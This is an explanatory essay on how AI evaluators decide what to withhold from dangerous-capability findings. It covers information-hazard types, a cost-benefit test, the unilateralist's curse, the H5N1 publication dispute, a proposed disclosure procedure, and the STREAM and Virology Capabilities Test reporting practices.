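# Publication clearance, confidentiality and information hazards in technical AI governance

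## What is withheld, by whom and why

Technical AI governance researchers test AI models, and the safeguards developers build around them, to inform public decisions such as whether a model is fit for release or what a regulator should require of its developer. Their basic activity is evaluation, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) defines broadly to include any measurement or analysis of an AI system or the organisation that runs it. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can help with serious harm, such as a cyberattack or the making of a biological weapon. Both developers and third-party evaluators run these tests. Third-party evaluators are organisations outside the developer that test its models or review its safety claims. A pre-deployment evaluation is one carried out before the model's public release.

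Evaluators rarely publish everything they learn. Some of it is an information hazard, meaning true information that could do harm if it spread. Some is classified, meaning that a state has formally marked it as secret and only cleared people may see it. Some reached the evaluator under a confidentiality agreement, or non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that limits what the recipient may do with the information. An employer, sponsor or supplier of information may therefore insist on checking a manuscript before release (pre-publication review) and may ask for specific passages to be removed (redaction).

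### One finding and its six parts

Suppose outside evaluators have access to a model that its developer has not yet released. They recruit people with almost no laboratory experience and give them a task that uses harmless materials to stand in for a dangerous one. Half of them can use the model and the internet, the rest can use only the internet, and the people with the model do clearly better. Evaluators call this design a human uplift study. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), describes such studies as measuring whether AI improves people's performance over a status quo such as internet search.

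The example is invented, but a real study closely resembles it. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 novices spent eight weeks in a laboratory in the summer of 2025. Seventy-seven could use the leading AI models of the time without their safety classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous requests, and 76 had only the internet. The groups did not differ significantly on the main measure, completion of the core sequence of tasks (5.2% with AI, 6.6% without). The invented team has a harder publishing problem because its result is positive and its model is still a company secret.

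The headline result is that novices with the model succeeded more often. Legislators and regulators want this published, and the developer's customers would too. Nobody could learn how to do the task from it. The developer may worry about its reputation and want to withhold the result until the safeguards are better, or permanently. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists reputational damage among the risks a company takes when it gives outsiders access. A security official might object that attackers could learn from the result which model is worth stealing or tricking.

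Readers need the comparison group's result to interpret the headline figure. In one task of the real trial, growing cells in culture, 68.8% of the novices with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those with the internet. The first figure looks much more alarming without the second. It is hard to think of a safety reason for withholding the comparison group's result. A breakdown by step is more sensitive, because it shows where novices get stuck and which of those obstacles a model removes.

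Other researchers want the test questions so they can judge whether the test measures what the team says it measures. But in biology, the questions and answer key may contain information that should not circulate, as Brundage and colleagues point out. And once any test's questions are public, they may end up in developers' training data, after which a good score proves little.

The transcripts record what the participants typed and what the model replied. They are the most dangerous thing the team holds because they contain the useful advice, and participants also have a claim to privacy. But they are the best evidence of why the result came out as it did. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the real trial's chats and laboratory notebooks for one task. Under the original coding, 56 people in the AI group chose the right materials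 and only 12 of them went on to succeed, which suggested that the obstacle was a lack of practical skill. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a workable combination of materials and method. The success rate in the lab could therefore have been as high as 41%, and wrong advice from the models may explain part of the failure. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes, so the trial's null result is less reassuring than it first looked. Readers could not have learned this from the headline and the comparison figure, and the trial's data-availability statement lists the pre-registration appendix and the statistical plan but no chat logs.

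The prompting method can also be withheld. It is part of elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's best performance. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025), describes the usual techniques, which include rewording prompts, training the model further on the kind of task being tested, attaching software tools and breaking the safeguards. Other evaluators need to know which techniques the team used, because weak elicitation can make a capable model look harmless. A malicious reader could use the same account as instructions. The developer needs it most, to fix the weakness it describes.

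The last kind of withheld material is facts about the developer. Charnock and colleagues divide what a company gives evaluators into access to the model, information about it, and time to test it. The information can include training data, internal test results and details of the safeguards, all of it of interest to competitors and some of it to attackers. Even with narrow technical access, an evaluator may work out a model's size and architecture from the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word. But readers need some of these facts to judge an evaluation. A finding of "no danger" after four days with a restricted version of the model is weaker evidence than the same finding after two months with the safeguards off.

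### Four reasons for withholding

Some information is dangerous to the public because of what it contains, regardless of who owns it or whether they object to its release. The remedy is to remove the dangerous passage or make it less specific, and to give the full version to people who need it, which is called tiered access. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian government's industry department, starts from openness as the default and distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments and independent overseers, and developers, who may need the details of a vulnerability to fix it. If a set of questions is hazardous, it suggests publishing how the evaluator built and checked the set, perhaps with invented examples, instead of the questions themselves. People disagree about how to decide when information is too hazardous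 to publish. A technique for bypassing one model's safeguards becomes much less useful once the developer fixes the vulnerability, while a dangerous laboratory method stays dangerous for as long as it works.

State secrecy depends on whether material is marked as classified, so an evaluator who is certain that a passage is harmless still may not publish it. Editing the passage does not remove the restriction, because only the state can lift the classification or approve an unclassified version. Secret material can enter a study before testing begins. AISI notes that working out in detail how a model could lead to harm often requires highly sensitive information about threat actors, so an ordinary-looking test may rest on intelligence. Secrecy can also keep findings from the developer. AISI wrote that it was still working out how to tell a company about findings that might bear on national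 security, although the company would be the first to hear if danger were the only concern.

Commercial confidentiality is a promise to a company, which can waive it by email, so most of the remedy lies in what the two sides sign before the work starts. Charnock and colleagues suggest borrowing measures from other industries for use during the work: temporary accounts that expire automatically, access limited to what the role requires, and rooms where reviewers read documents on site. Afterwards, an independent reader can see the unredacted report and state publicly whether the redactions were reasonable.

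The fourth reason, unrelated to harm, is to keep a test usable. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises keeping questions or answers private to reduce contamination, which occurs when a model has trained on the test it is given. ISED would publish some of a test and hold the rest back as a control, though it concedes that the amount is unsettled and that only a large held-back share makes much difference. The developer is the main party that must not see the private material, so evaluators ask for guarantees that the company will not log their queries. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, retain or train on those queries without consent. The need for secrecy ends when the evaluator retires the test.

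A remedy for one of these problems may not help with another, and can make it worse. If the invented team sends the developer its complete transcripts, this helps to repair the safeguards but may spoil the test for the next model. A security clearance lets a reader see secret documents but does not release anyone from an NDA. Waiting ninety days may suit a company that is about to launch a product, but it does not make a dangerous protocol any safer.

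Readers can't see what has been withheld, so one reason for withholding it can be used to hide another. Sometimes both reasons are real. UK AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) observes that some developers of such tools publish only partial information, and that they may do so to protect commercial value as well as to limit misuse. But a company with an embarrassing result has a strong incentive to cite public danger, since that sounds better than lost sales. Governments can use national security in the same way, and evaluators with a weak method can decline to show it by saying that the test must stay secret to remain useful.

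How often this happens is unknown. Brundage and colleagues accept that information hazards justify some gaps in public reporting, but hold that they come nowhere near explaining all of them. This is the judgement of people who work in and around the field and is not based on a count, but parts of it are easy to check. Disclosing how long testing lasted, who did the evaluation or who paid for it would not help anyone build a weapon, so information hazards are a poor explanation for leaving these details out of a report.

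No common rule yet settles the harder cases. Members of the international network agreed after meetings in San Diego in 2025 that evaluations should be transparent and, in principle, repeatable. But UK AISI's account of the discussions, *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, lists what evaluators should share as an open question.

### Four kinds of organisation

What happens to the invented team's finding depends heavily on where the team works, especially on who funds the team, who gives it access to the model, and who can forbid publication.

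| Organisation | Who pays | Who supplies access | Who can forbid publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | Taxpayers, through a ministry | AI companies, mostly by choice | Its own government; a company, for what it supplied in confidence |
| Contract researcher | The sponsor of the project | The sponsor, or a company working with it | The sponsor, if the contract says so; the state, for classified work |
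| Nonprofit | Donors, sometimes AI companies | AI companies, by agreement | The company, as far as the agreement allows |
| University | Grants and public funds | Often nobody, since the public version is enough | Ordinarily nobody, unless the researchers accept restrictions |

The categories overlap. RAND, for example, is a nonprofit that does much of its work under contract, so the terms of the particular project are more informative than the category.

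Government institutes such as UK AISI and CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre (renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026), have readers whom the other three often lack. AISI shares its findings directly with leading AI companies, UK officials and allied governments, so a result can affect decisions without being published. Internally, it restricts information to named lists of staff and gives each main company and each pre-deployment exercise a code name. A government can also stop publication outright, as the US did in 2026. Most institutes rely on companies to grant access voluntarily, but the European Union requires companies to open general-purpose models to the European Commission's evaluators. The Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August 2026, covers the technical means of doing so. It also protects confidential information, so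 the access requirement does not make publication compulsory.

What a contract researcher can publish depends mainly on the contract. The sponsor may have only the right to read a draft and comment, or it may have a publication veto, which is a legal right to block a finding from being published, even if the sponsor never uses it. University researchers are usually free to publish by default. US rules exempt fundamental research from many controls, where "fundamental" means that the results are ordinarily published. A university team that tests a publicly sold model doesn't need a company's permission to report its findings, but it cannot study the unreleased model in the example unless someone grants it access, and that person can set conditions.

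Nonprofits get most of their money from philanthropy and payments from AI companies. Nonprofits that test unreleased models, such as METR, do so under agreements with the developers. Brundage and colleagues describe these agreements as individually negotiated and confidential, with terms that regulators and the public usually cannot see. Funders can also have a say in publication. Hong and colleagues report that an advisory board weighed the ethical risks of publishing the novice trial and then authorised publication. Two of the funders, including the industry-led Frontier Model Forum, each had a representative on the board, though funders had no authority over the trial's design or conduct.

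An evaluator with full editorial control can decide what its report concludes and how it says so, without a company veto, but it may still hold back because companies choose whom to admit next time. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators who depend on companies' goodwill may feel pressure to avoid findings or disclosures that could lead companies to deny them access.

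## Deciding whether a finding is too dangerous to publish

Someone has to judge whether a finding is dangerous, because an evaluator can't check this the way they can check whether a state has classified a passage or an NDA covers it. Whoever makes that judgment usually doesn't know who will read the report or what those readers could do with it.

Much of the vocabulary for discussing dangerous findings comes from philosophy. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) classifies such hazards partly by the form the information takes, and four of those forms appear in the invented uplift study.

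The answer key and the transcripts are data hazards, meaning specific details that somebody could use directly to cause harm. Bostrom's examples are a pathogen's genetic sequence and a bomb blueprint. An idea hazard is a general idea that can be dangerous even without such details, because a well-prepared reader can sometimes work them out from the idea, or just from learning that something is possible. For example, one sentence on the kind of prompting that got past the model's safeguards might be enough for a skilled attacker, even if the team publishes none of its prompts.

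The headline result is mainly an attention hazard. It contains no instructions, but an attacker has to find the promising options among many ways to do harm. Reporting that novices do better with this model narrows that search, and the breakdown by step narrows it further. Bostrom stresses that this can happen even when every fact is already public. A template hazard comes from an example that others can imitate, such as a firm's way of organising its work or a bad role model. The study's routine of having novices work through a task with a model might count as one, though this category fits the study least well of the four.

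Knowing the type of hazard helps in deciding what to redact. Deleting the answer key addresses a data hazard but not an attention hazard. Secrecy can make an attention hazard worse, because an adversary who notices that someone is hiding an idea may conclude that it is valuable. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it.

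But almost any finding fits one of these types, and Bostrom did not try to estimate how common or serious the harms are. He argued that the best response is often to carry on as if the hazard did not exist, because the information does more good than harm. He also warned that restrictions on information have often served special interests.

### Weighing the benefit against the added risk

Whether to publish is therefore a matter of comparison. Let B be the value of publication to defenders and policymakers, and H the harm if somebody misuses the finding. Let p₁ be the chance of that misuse if the team publishes, and p₀ the chance if it does not. Publication is worthwhile when

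B > (p₁ − p₀) × H

The subtraction accounts for what attackers already know. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) treats information as high-risk only if it adds significantly to the capacity for harm that widely available information already gives. Suppose the chance of a serious attack is 2 in 1,000 when attackers have only textbooks and the internet, and 3 in 1,000 when they also have the team's test questions. Publishing the questions then adds 1 in 1,000 to the risk.

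The table works through three parts of the invented study, with H set at $10 billion. All the figures are made up for illustration.

| What the team releases | Benefit | Added chance of misuse | Expected harm | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline result, to everyone now | $20 million | 1 in 100,000 | $100,000 | Publish |
| Test questions, to everyone now | $2 million | 1 in 1,000 | $10 million | Withhold |
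| Test questions, to vetted researchers | $1.5 million | 1 in 100,000 | $100,000 | Share |
| Prompting method, to everyone now | $3 million | 1 in 1,000 | $10 million | Withhold |
| Prompting method, to everyone after the developer's fix | $2 million | 1 in 20,000 | $500,000 | Publish |

The three parts of this study therefore need different release decisions. The headline finding can be published immediately. The test questions should go only to vetted researchers, who can check the test almost as well as the public could. The prompting method should go to the developer immediately and to everyone else once the problem is fixed.

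The team does not need exact probabilities. Dividing the benefit by the harm gives the added risk at which publication stops being worthwhile. For the headline that is 1 in 500, so the team could have underestimated the risk a hundredfold and would still be right to publish. The prompting method has much less room for error, because after the fix its break-even point is 1 in 5,000, only four times the estimated risk. If H were $100 billion, the expected harm would be $5 million and the team should keep the method private.

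Doubt about the estimate can also change the answer. Suppose the team gives the fix a 20% chance of failing, which would put the added risk back at 1 in 1,000. The average risk is then 0.8 × 0.00005 + 0.2 × 0.001 = 0.00024, and the expected harm is $2.4 million, more than the $2 million benefit. Lewis and colleagues say that uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution, because underestimating it does more harm than overestimating it. They add that information that reduces this uncertainty is very valuable, so the obvious step here is to test the fix before publishing.

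The added risk also depends on the attackers. If they are few and sophisticated, they could probably rediscover an easy trick themselves, so publishing it gives them little. Lewis and colleagues warn that publicising even an easy trick can be risky when there are many unsophisticated attackers, because many of them would never have found it. If an attack requires several pieces of knowledge, the piece hardest to discover is the most hazardous, which is a reason to be more careful about publishing the breakdown by step than the overall score.

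The benefit of publishing is easy to underrate because nobody sees the work that secrecy prevents. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently did not neutralise. They withheld its genetic sequence, and the journal agreed because no antitoxin was available. Lewis and colleagues point out that withholding the sequence also limited how many groups could work on a treatment. When other laboratories received samples of the bacterium, their tests contradicted the original findings about the sequence and the antitoxins. The toxin was less of a threat than it had seemed, and secrecy had made that harder to discover. If the invented team hides its whole method, a mistake behind its alarming result could go unnoticed for the same reason.

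### When publication helps defenders more than attackers

In 2019 OpenAI delayed the full release of its text generator GPT-2 over worries about misuse. Supporters and critics of the delay both borrowed arguments from computer security. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, doubted that those arguments would apply to AI, and asked what determines whether a publication helps attackers or defenders more.

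The danger of publishing a finding depends partly on whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. The attackers who gain most are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". The danger also depends on whether defenders already know about the problem, how many of them will work on it, whether a solution exists and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it.

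Disclosing a software flaw often helps defence, at least after the vendor has had time to prepare. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves. Disclosure is riskier in biology because some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against (Shevlane and Dafoe's example is HIV). A paper on how to make such a virus may help an attacker while giving defenders little to work with. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that disclosure is less likely to help defence in AI than in software, since much AI misuse exploits ordinary social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice, that can't be patched. Criminals had already cloned a chief executive's voice to steal money by telephone.

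Shevlane and Dafoe worry about biology mostly because defences are weak, but attackers also have to be able to use what they read. A ready-made software exploit may take very little skill to run. The null result of the 2025 novice trial suggests that written help gets novices less far in a laboratory than it would in software, which would partly offset the weak defences. The trial is only indirect evidence, because it tested help from AI models and not the effect of publishing a paper, and the reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues weakens that evidence further.

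Shevlane and Dafoe noted that less capable attackers struggle to use a paper that comes without code. Coding agents may be removing this obstacle too. If an agent can write the code from the paper's description, withholding the code protects much less. UK AISI devoted its 2026 study of biological AI tools to this question.

Some biological risks also have software remedies. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* discusses flaws that a programmer could in principle repair in the tools that screen orders for synthetic DNA. It advises taking as few steps as possible towards a physical demonstration, because proving that a flaw works in practice can add to the information hazard. The invented study also combines a biological risk with a partial software remedy. A developer that runs its own model can fix the safeguards for all its users at once, but it cannot fix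 copies that people have already downloaded, and no update will change the biology. When assessing a particular finding, it is therefore more useful to ask who can fix the weakness, and how soon, than which field it belongs to.

Researchers often argue that another group will publish soon anyway, or that their paper adds little to the existing literature. Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude both arguments from the calculation and have researchers ask what decision they want the whole field to make. Lewis and colleagues, however, count what is already available, which seems right for work already in print, since the invented team cannot withdraw a published textbook. For work that others might publish, Shevlane and Dafoe's rule is safer. If ten groups each assume that another is about to publish, each will estimate that its own paper adds almost no risk, and all ten may release something that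 none would have released alone.

### When several groups hold the same finding

Even when groups judge independently and in good faith, a dangerous finding can get out because only one of them has to publish it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this problem the unilateralist's curse. Suppose ten groups discover the same prompting method, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 65%. With two groups it would be 19%, and with twenty it would be 88%.

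The calculation assumes that the groups make mistakes independently. Evaluators who share a threat model and read the same papers will tend to make the same mistakes, which brings the figure down towards 10%. The curse also grows with the number of groups, so it hardly applies while only one evaluator has access to an unreleased model, and is stronger once the model is public and any university can test it.

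Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. Groups can share their evidence before deciding, although sharing it may itself be hazardous. Each group can demand a larger margin of benefit before it acts alone, much as a sensible bidder at an auction bids below their own estimate because the winner has probably overestimated. The groups can also vote. If at least six of the ten must judge the method safe before anyone publishes, the chance of a wrong release falls from 65% to about 0.015%, again assuming the groups make mistakes independently.

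Deferring to the most cautious group gives every group a veto, so a single group that is nervous or has something to hide can suppress work that nearly everyone else thinks worth publishing. If the method is safe to publish and each of ten groups has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it dangerous, there is a 65% chance that at least one will block it. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the unilateralist's curse in reverse, and mention vetoes in the UN Security Council. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, notes that where any one actor can block a project, each should raise its estimate of the benefit.

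Bostrom and colleagues also raise a historical objection to their own argument, which is that a good deal of progress came from people who defied their peers. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote among colleagues with access to them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, builds on this objection. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that strong deference to authority may once have offset the curse. Armstrong adds that institutions already catch many individual errors. For example, a researcher can send a promising drug molecule forward despite doubts because later trials will look for side effects. On this view the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and Armstrong put future AI in all three groups.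 This is a fair case for some deference in dangerous-capability work, to a majority or an established review body rather than to whichever group is most worried.

### The H5N1 papers of 2011–12

In 2011, US officials asked a single committee, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, for advice on whether two papers about H5N1 bird flu were too dangerous to publish. The virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered it so that it could spread between ferrets, which researchers often use as a model for human flu. Fouchier's team submitted its paper to *Science* and Kawaoka's to *Nature*. Epstein (2025) explains in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that the board had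 no legal power to stop or change the articles.

In December 2011 all 23 board members voted to recommend that the journals remove key details, according to *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012). *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* reports that their main reason was that the benefits for science and public health did not justify the risk of deliberate misuse. Their second was the danger of accidents in laboratories that repeated the work. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* quotes the chair as saying that the board did not mean to keep the details from people with a legitimate need for them. Both journals agreed voluntarily, but *Science* wanted a written government plan for getting the details to responsible scientists. In January, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, but the pause lasted about a year.

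In February 2012 a group of 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries met at the World Health Organization and called for the papers to be published in full rather than redacted. The US government then asked the board to consider revised manuscripts, which had more information on how the altered viruses spread. In March the board reversed its position and supported publication, unanimously for one paper and by 12 votes to 6 for the other. *Nature* published its paper online on 2 May, and *Science* followed later that year.

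Members had come to think the research less dangerous than it first appeared. But board member Ken Berns told Holtcamp that they had also found redaction unworkable. There was no good international mechanism for passing the details to people who needed them, and no agency was willing to take on the job. Without the restricted sharing it had chosen, the board was left with full publication or something close to suppression, which would have kept flu-monitoring laboratories from learning which mutations to look for. The reversal is therefore weak evidence that the board misjudged the danger in December.

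The review also came very late. Fouchier had presented the work at a conference in September 2011, before the board considered the papers. Lewis and colleagues point out that a public dispute over whether to release something also draws attention to it. A White House policy of March 2012 moved the review of such research earlier, to the funding stage, before there is a manuscript.

### Navaie's procedure for withholding material

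In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) proposes a procedure for recording the reasons for withholding a finding and letting others challenge them. It is part of a broader code of research practice, which Navaie presents as a proposal, not a validated method. The code has four disclosure levels, and the last column of the table shows how they apply to the invented study.

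| Level | What the researchers release | Invented study |
|---|---|---|
| L0, public | Code, data where the law allows, the test procedure and overall results | Headline and comparison results |
| L1, public with redactions | The same material without sensitive prompts, model weights or details of attacks | Account of how the team tested the model |
| L2, controlled access | Sensitive material, to vetted outsiders who agree to conditions | Test questions |
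| L3, delayed release | The existence of the restriction and the reason for it now, the material later | Prompting method |

Navaie calls this a ladder, but the levels can overlap. For example, the team could give the prompting method to vetted evaluators now and publish it after the fix.

To restrict anything, a team must convene a committee of the principal investigator, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study and at least one outside expert in the subject. Where the knowledge is proprietary, a company may use its internal safety team instead of the outside expert, but it still needs a named external reviewer for claims that a method reduces catastrophic risk. If a finding will be used to justify a model's release or a government decision, as the invented team's would be, Navaie says a standing body similar to a university ethics board must decide and keep minutes.

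The committee completes and signs a written justification with five parts:

- who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale
- how plausible the misuse is and how much harm it would do
- whether redaction, aggregation or controlled access could reduce the risk
- which disclosure level applies
- a date or condition for reconsidering the restriction

A missing part is itself a reason to refuse the restriction. A public log then records the disclosure level, the kinds of material withheld, the review date and the names of the committee members who signed. Critics can object that the restriction is too broad or has outlasted its review date, or that the committee was not independent enough. A new committee hears their challenge, but up to half of its members may have taken part in the original decision.

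The review date is an improvement because it stops a restriction from continuing only because everyone has forgotten it. The form should also make it harder to pass off commercial secrecy as safety, since a company that is only protecting its sales has no attacker to describe. However, Navaie intends the four levels to cover trade secrets too, and it is unclear how a company with an honest commercial reason would fill in a form about misuse.

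A bigger weakness is that the form covers only harm. None of its five parts requires the committee to state what defenders would lose from a restriction, or what an attacker could already find, so a committee could complete it conscientiously and still withhold the botulinum sequence. Adding an entry for each would fix this. Navaie also does not say how a divided committee should decide. If any member can insist on a restriction, the veto problem returns, and if every member must sign a restriction, any one of them can force publication by refusing. Controlled access also needs somebody to run it, a job that no agency would take on in 2012.

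Navaie's small audit tested another part of the code, a scheme for scoring papers from 0 to 2 on principles such as transparency and independent verification. Navaie's team applied it to eight influential papers on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. One person did most of the scoring. A second scored three of the papers and agreed with the first on 83% of the 24 shared scores (weighted kappa, which allows for chance agreement, was 0.79). This is some evidence that different people can apply the scheme similarly, although three papers is a very small overlap. The sample was not random, so the low scores (both papers on safety testing got zero for transparency) are weak evidence of how common such problems are. The team did not convene a committee, complete a justification or hear an appeal. It is still unknown whether the procedure would lead to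 better decisions about dangerous findings, or how long it would delay publication.

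## Reporting a dangerous capability without the dangerous details

A team that withholds part of a finding still has to write a report that people can believe. The hypothetical uplift team wants to publish an alarming headline while withholding its test questions, its transcripts and, for now, its prompting method. Evaluators usually combine several kinds of partial release, which differ in how much a sceptical reader can check.

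### What readers can check and what they must trust

Evaluators most often publish aggregate scores, such as the share of questions a model got right. Readers can compare a score with those of other models or human experts. If they know the number of questions and runs, they can also judge whether a gap is larger than chance would produce. But they have to trust that the questions test something dangerous and that the scoring was sensible.

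Scoring choices, such as how to count refusals, can change a result a great deal. SecureBio, a nonprofit that builds biosecurity tests, reported that Opus 4 and GPT 5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in two of its tests. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) counted a refusal as zero on its long virology tasks. Suppose a model refuses 60% of the questions and gets 80% of the rest right. It scores 32% if refusals count as failures and 80% if the evaluator leaves them out. The higher figure better indicates what an attacker could get after breaking the safeguards, so readers need to know which one is reported.

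A general description of the task helps experts judge whether the test resembles a step that real attackers find hard, but they can rarely judge from it how hard the test is. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 used a few phrases to describe a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, point out that readers could not tell whether the questions required recall or planning, or whether they required broad summaries or fine technical detail. One sample question with the sensitive words removed would have made most of this clear, and publishing a single question carries little risk that future models will train on the test.

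If the evaluator seals the whole question set, readers can still compare scores across models, but they have to trust that the answer key is right and that the set has stayed the same. Only the few people who hold the set can find its mistakes, while any specialist can point out a wrong answer in a public test.

An evaluator who withholds details until a flaw is fixed needs readers' trust only temporarily. When the full report comes out, readers can check everything, including whether the early summary was exaggerated. This works best when the flaw can be fixed and the evaluator has committed to a publication date, because an evaluator who promises to publish "when it is safe" may never do so.

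Under tiered access through a third party, which corresponds to Navaie's controlled level, an outside body holds the sensitive material and decides who may see it. Most readers still can't check the details themselves, but they can ask whether qualified people have, and a qualified sceptic can apply for access. Readers have to trust the gatekeeper to admit critics as readily as supporters. In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), biosecurity researcher Jassi Pannu argued for this approach to hazardous biological data, saying that legitimate researchers should have access but nobody should post the data where downloads are anonymous. Pannu also said that no expert-backed guidance yet exists on which data is dangerous enough to matter, so a gatekeeper has to decide for itself which data to restrict.

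### The STREAM reporting standard

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a reader needs to judge a test whose details are partly secret. It is a checklist for model reports (also called system cards), the documents that developers publish about a new model's testing. McCaslin and colleagues revised it after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The first version covers only benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) for chemical and biological capabilities. Much of it also applies to uplift studies, but it would not be sufficient for one.

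STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups.

| Group | Criteria | What the report should state |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The attacker and capability of concern, what scores would show danger or its absence, and a sample question with an answer |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | The number of questions, the answer format, who wrote and checked the answer key, and how people or software did the grading |
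| Elicitation | 3 | The model version, the safeguards switched on, and the prompts, tools and computing limits |
| Performance | 3 | Average or best scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | How many human experts took the test, their qualifications, time and scores, or why there is no human comparison |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what would have changed it, a forecast, the time staff had to consider the results, and any disagreements |

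Each criterion has a minimum version, worth half a point, and a full version, worth one. The information must be in the model report itself, so a developer gets no credit for a figure that appears only in the benchmark's original paper.

Authors may redact a sample question heavily, provided readers can still see how complex the task is. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example that hides the organism and the procedure but shows the form of the question, the approximate length of each deleted passage and the question's difficulty relative to the rest of the test. A virologist could learn a fair amount from this example about whether the test is demanding, but it would reveal very little to someone hoping to carry out the procedure.

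For details that cannot appear even in redacted form, STREAM relies on attestation. The developer omits the detail from the model report but shares it with an independent party, such as a government AI institute. That party writes a statement about what it saw, which the developer includes in the report. STREAM then does not penalise the omission. For example, the invented team could withhold its prompting method and still satisfy sceptics about elicitation if an outside body confirmed that the method was thorough.

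An attestation is only as reliable as the outside party making it, and the developer normally chooses that party and decides what to show it. A statement like "We reviewed the methods and found them rigorous" could describe a month's work or an afternoon's. McCaslin and colleagues also say that STREAM measures only the quality of reporting. A developer could run a poor test, describe it perfectly and score full marks, although readers would at least have what they need to see that the test was poor.

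Reed and colleagues applied the checklist to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria they counted, 16 were met at least in part by one or more reports, and seven were met by none. No report gave a sample question, a full account of elicitation or a concrete statement of what evidence would have changed the conclusion. For their best-documented tests, OpenAI met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least in part, Anthropic 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind 5 of 19.

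All three graders had helped write STREAM, the standard they were applying, though they sent the results to the companies for comment. They also chose companies that were already among the most open. The three reports are too old to show what developers do now, and Reed and colleagues thought reporting was becoming more detailed. Still, much of the missing information would have been safe to publish. For example, Google DeepMind left out the human experts' scores, which would not help anyone misuse a model.

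### The Virology Capabilities Test

In 2025, SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which measures how well a model can work out what went wrong in a virology experiment. The Center for AI Safety's *An Expert Virology Benchmark* reports that virologists with PhDs wrote and checked the test's 322 questions, choosing problems whose answers are hard to find by searching the web. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* reports that 57 experts helped develop the test.

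*AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts on the questions each had answered.

The expert figure looks very low because of the answer format. The test-taker sees several statements and must pick out every correct one, so a single mistake loses the question. If a question has five statements and mistakes are independent, someone who judges each statement correctly 74% of the time will get 0.74^5, or about 22%, of the questions right. Someone who judges 85% of statements correctly will get about 44%. On these simplified assumptions, the model scores twice as high as the experts because it judges 85% of statements correctly instead of 74%. The model is still clearly ahead, but the experts know far more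 than a score of 22% suggests.

The test's designers excluded explicitly hazardous material, so the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) cautions that a high score shows relevant knowledge, not the ability to help with an attack from beginning to end. SecureBio also keeps the full question set private but lets developers run it. Outsiders get a public description, sample questions and aggregate scores, including those on SecureBio's dashboard, which covers nine companies' models.

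Details that readers cannot see have already caused confusion. OpenAI used an early variant of the test that asked for one correct answer per question, and reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, so o3 appeared to be no better than o1 at virology. When SecureBio tested the two models in the harder format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues think scores on the easier version may have reached a ceiling. OpenAI had disclosed the format it used, but only readers who knew about the harder one would have seen why it mattered.

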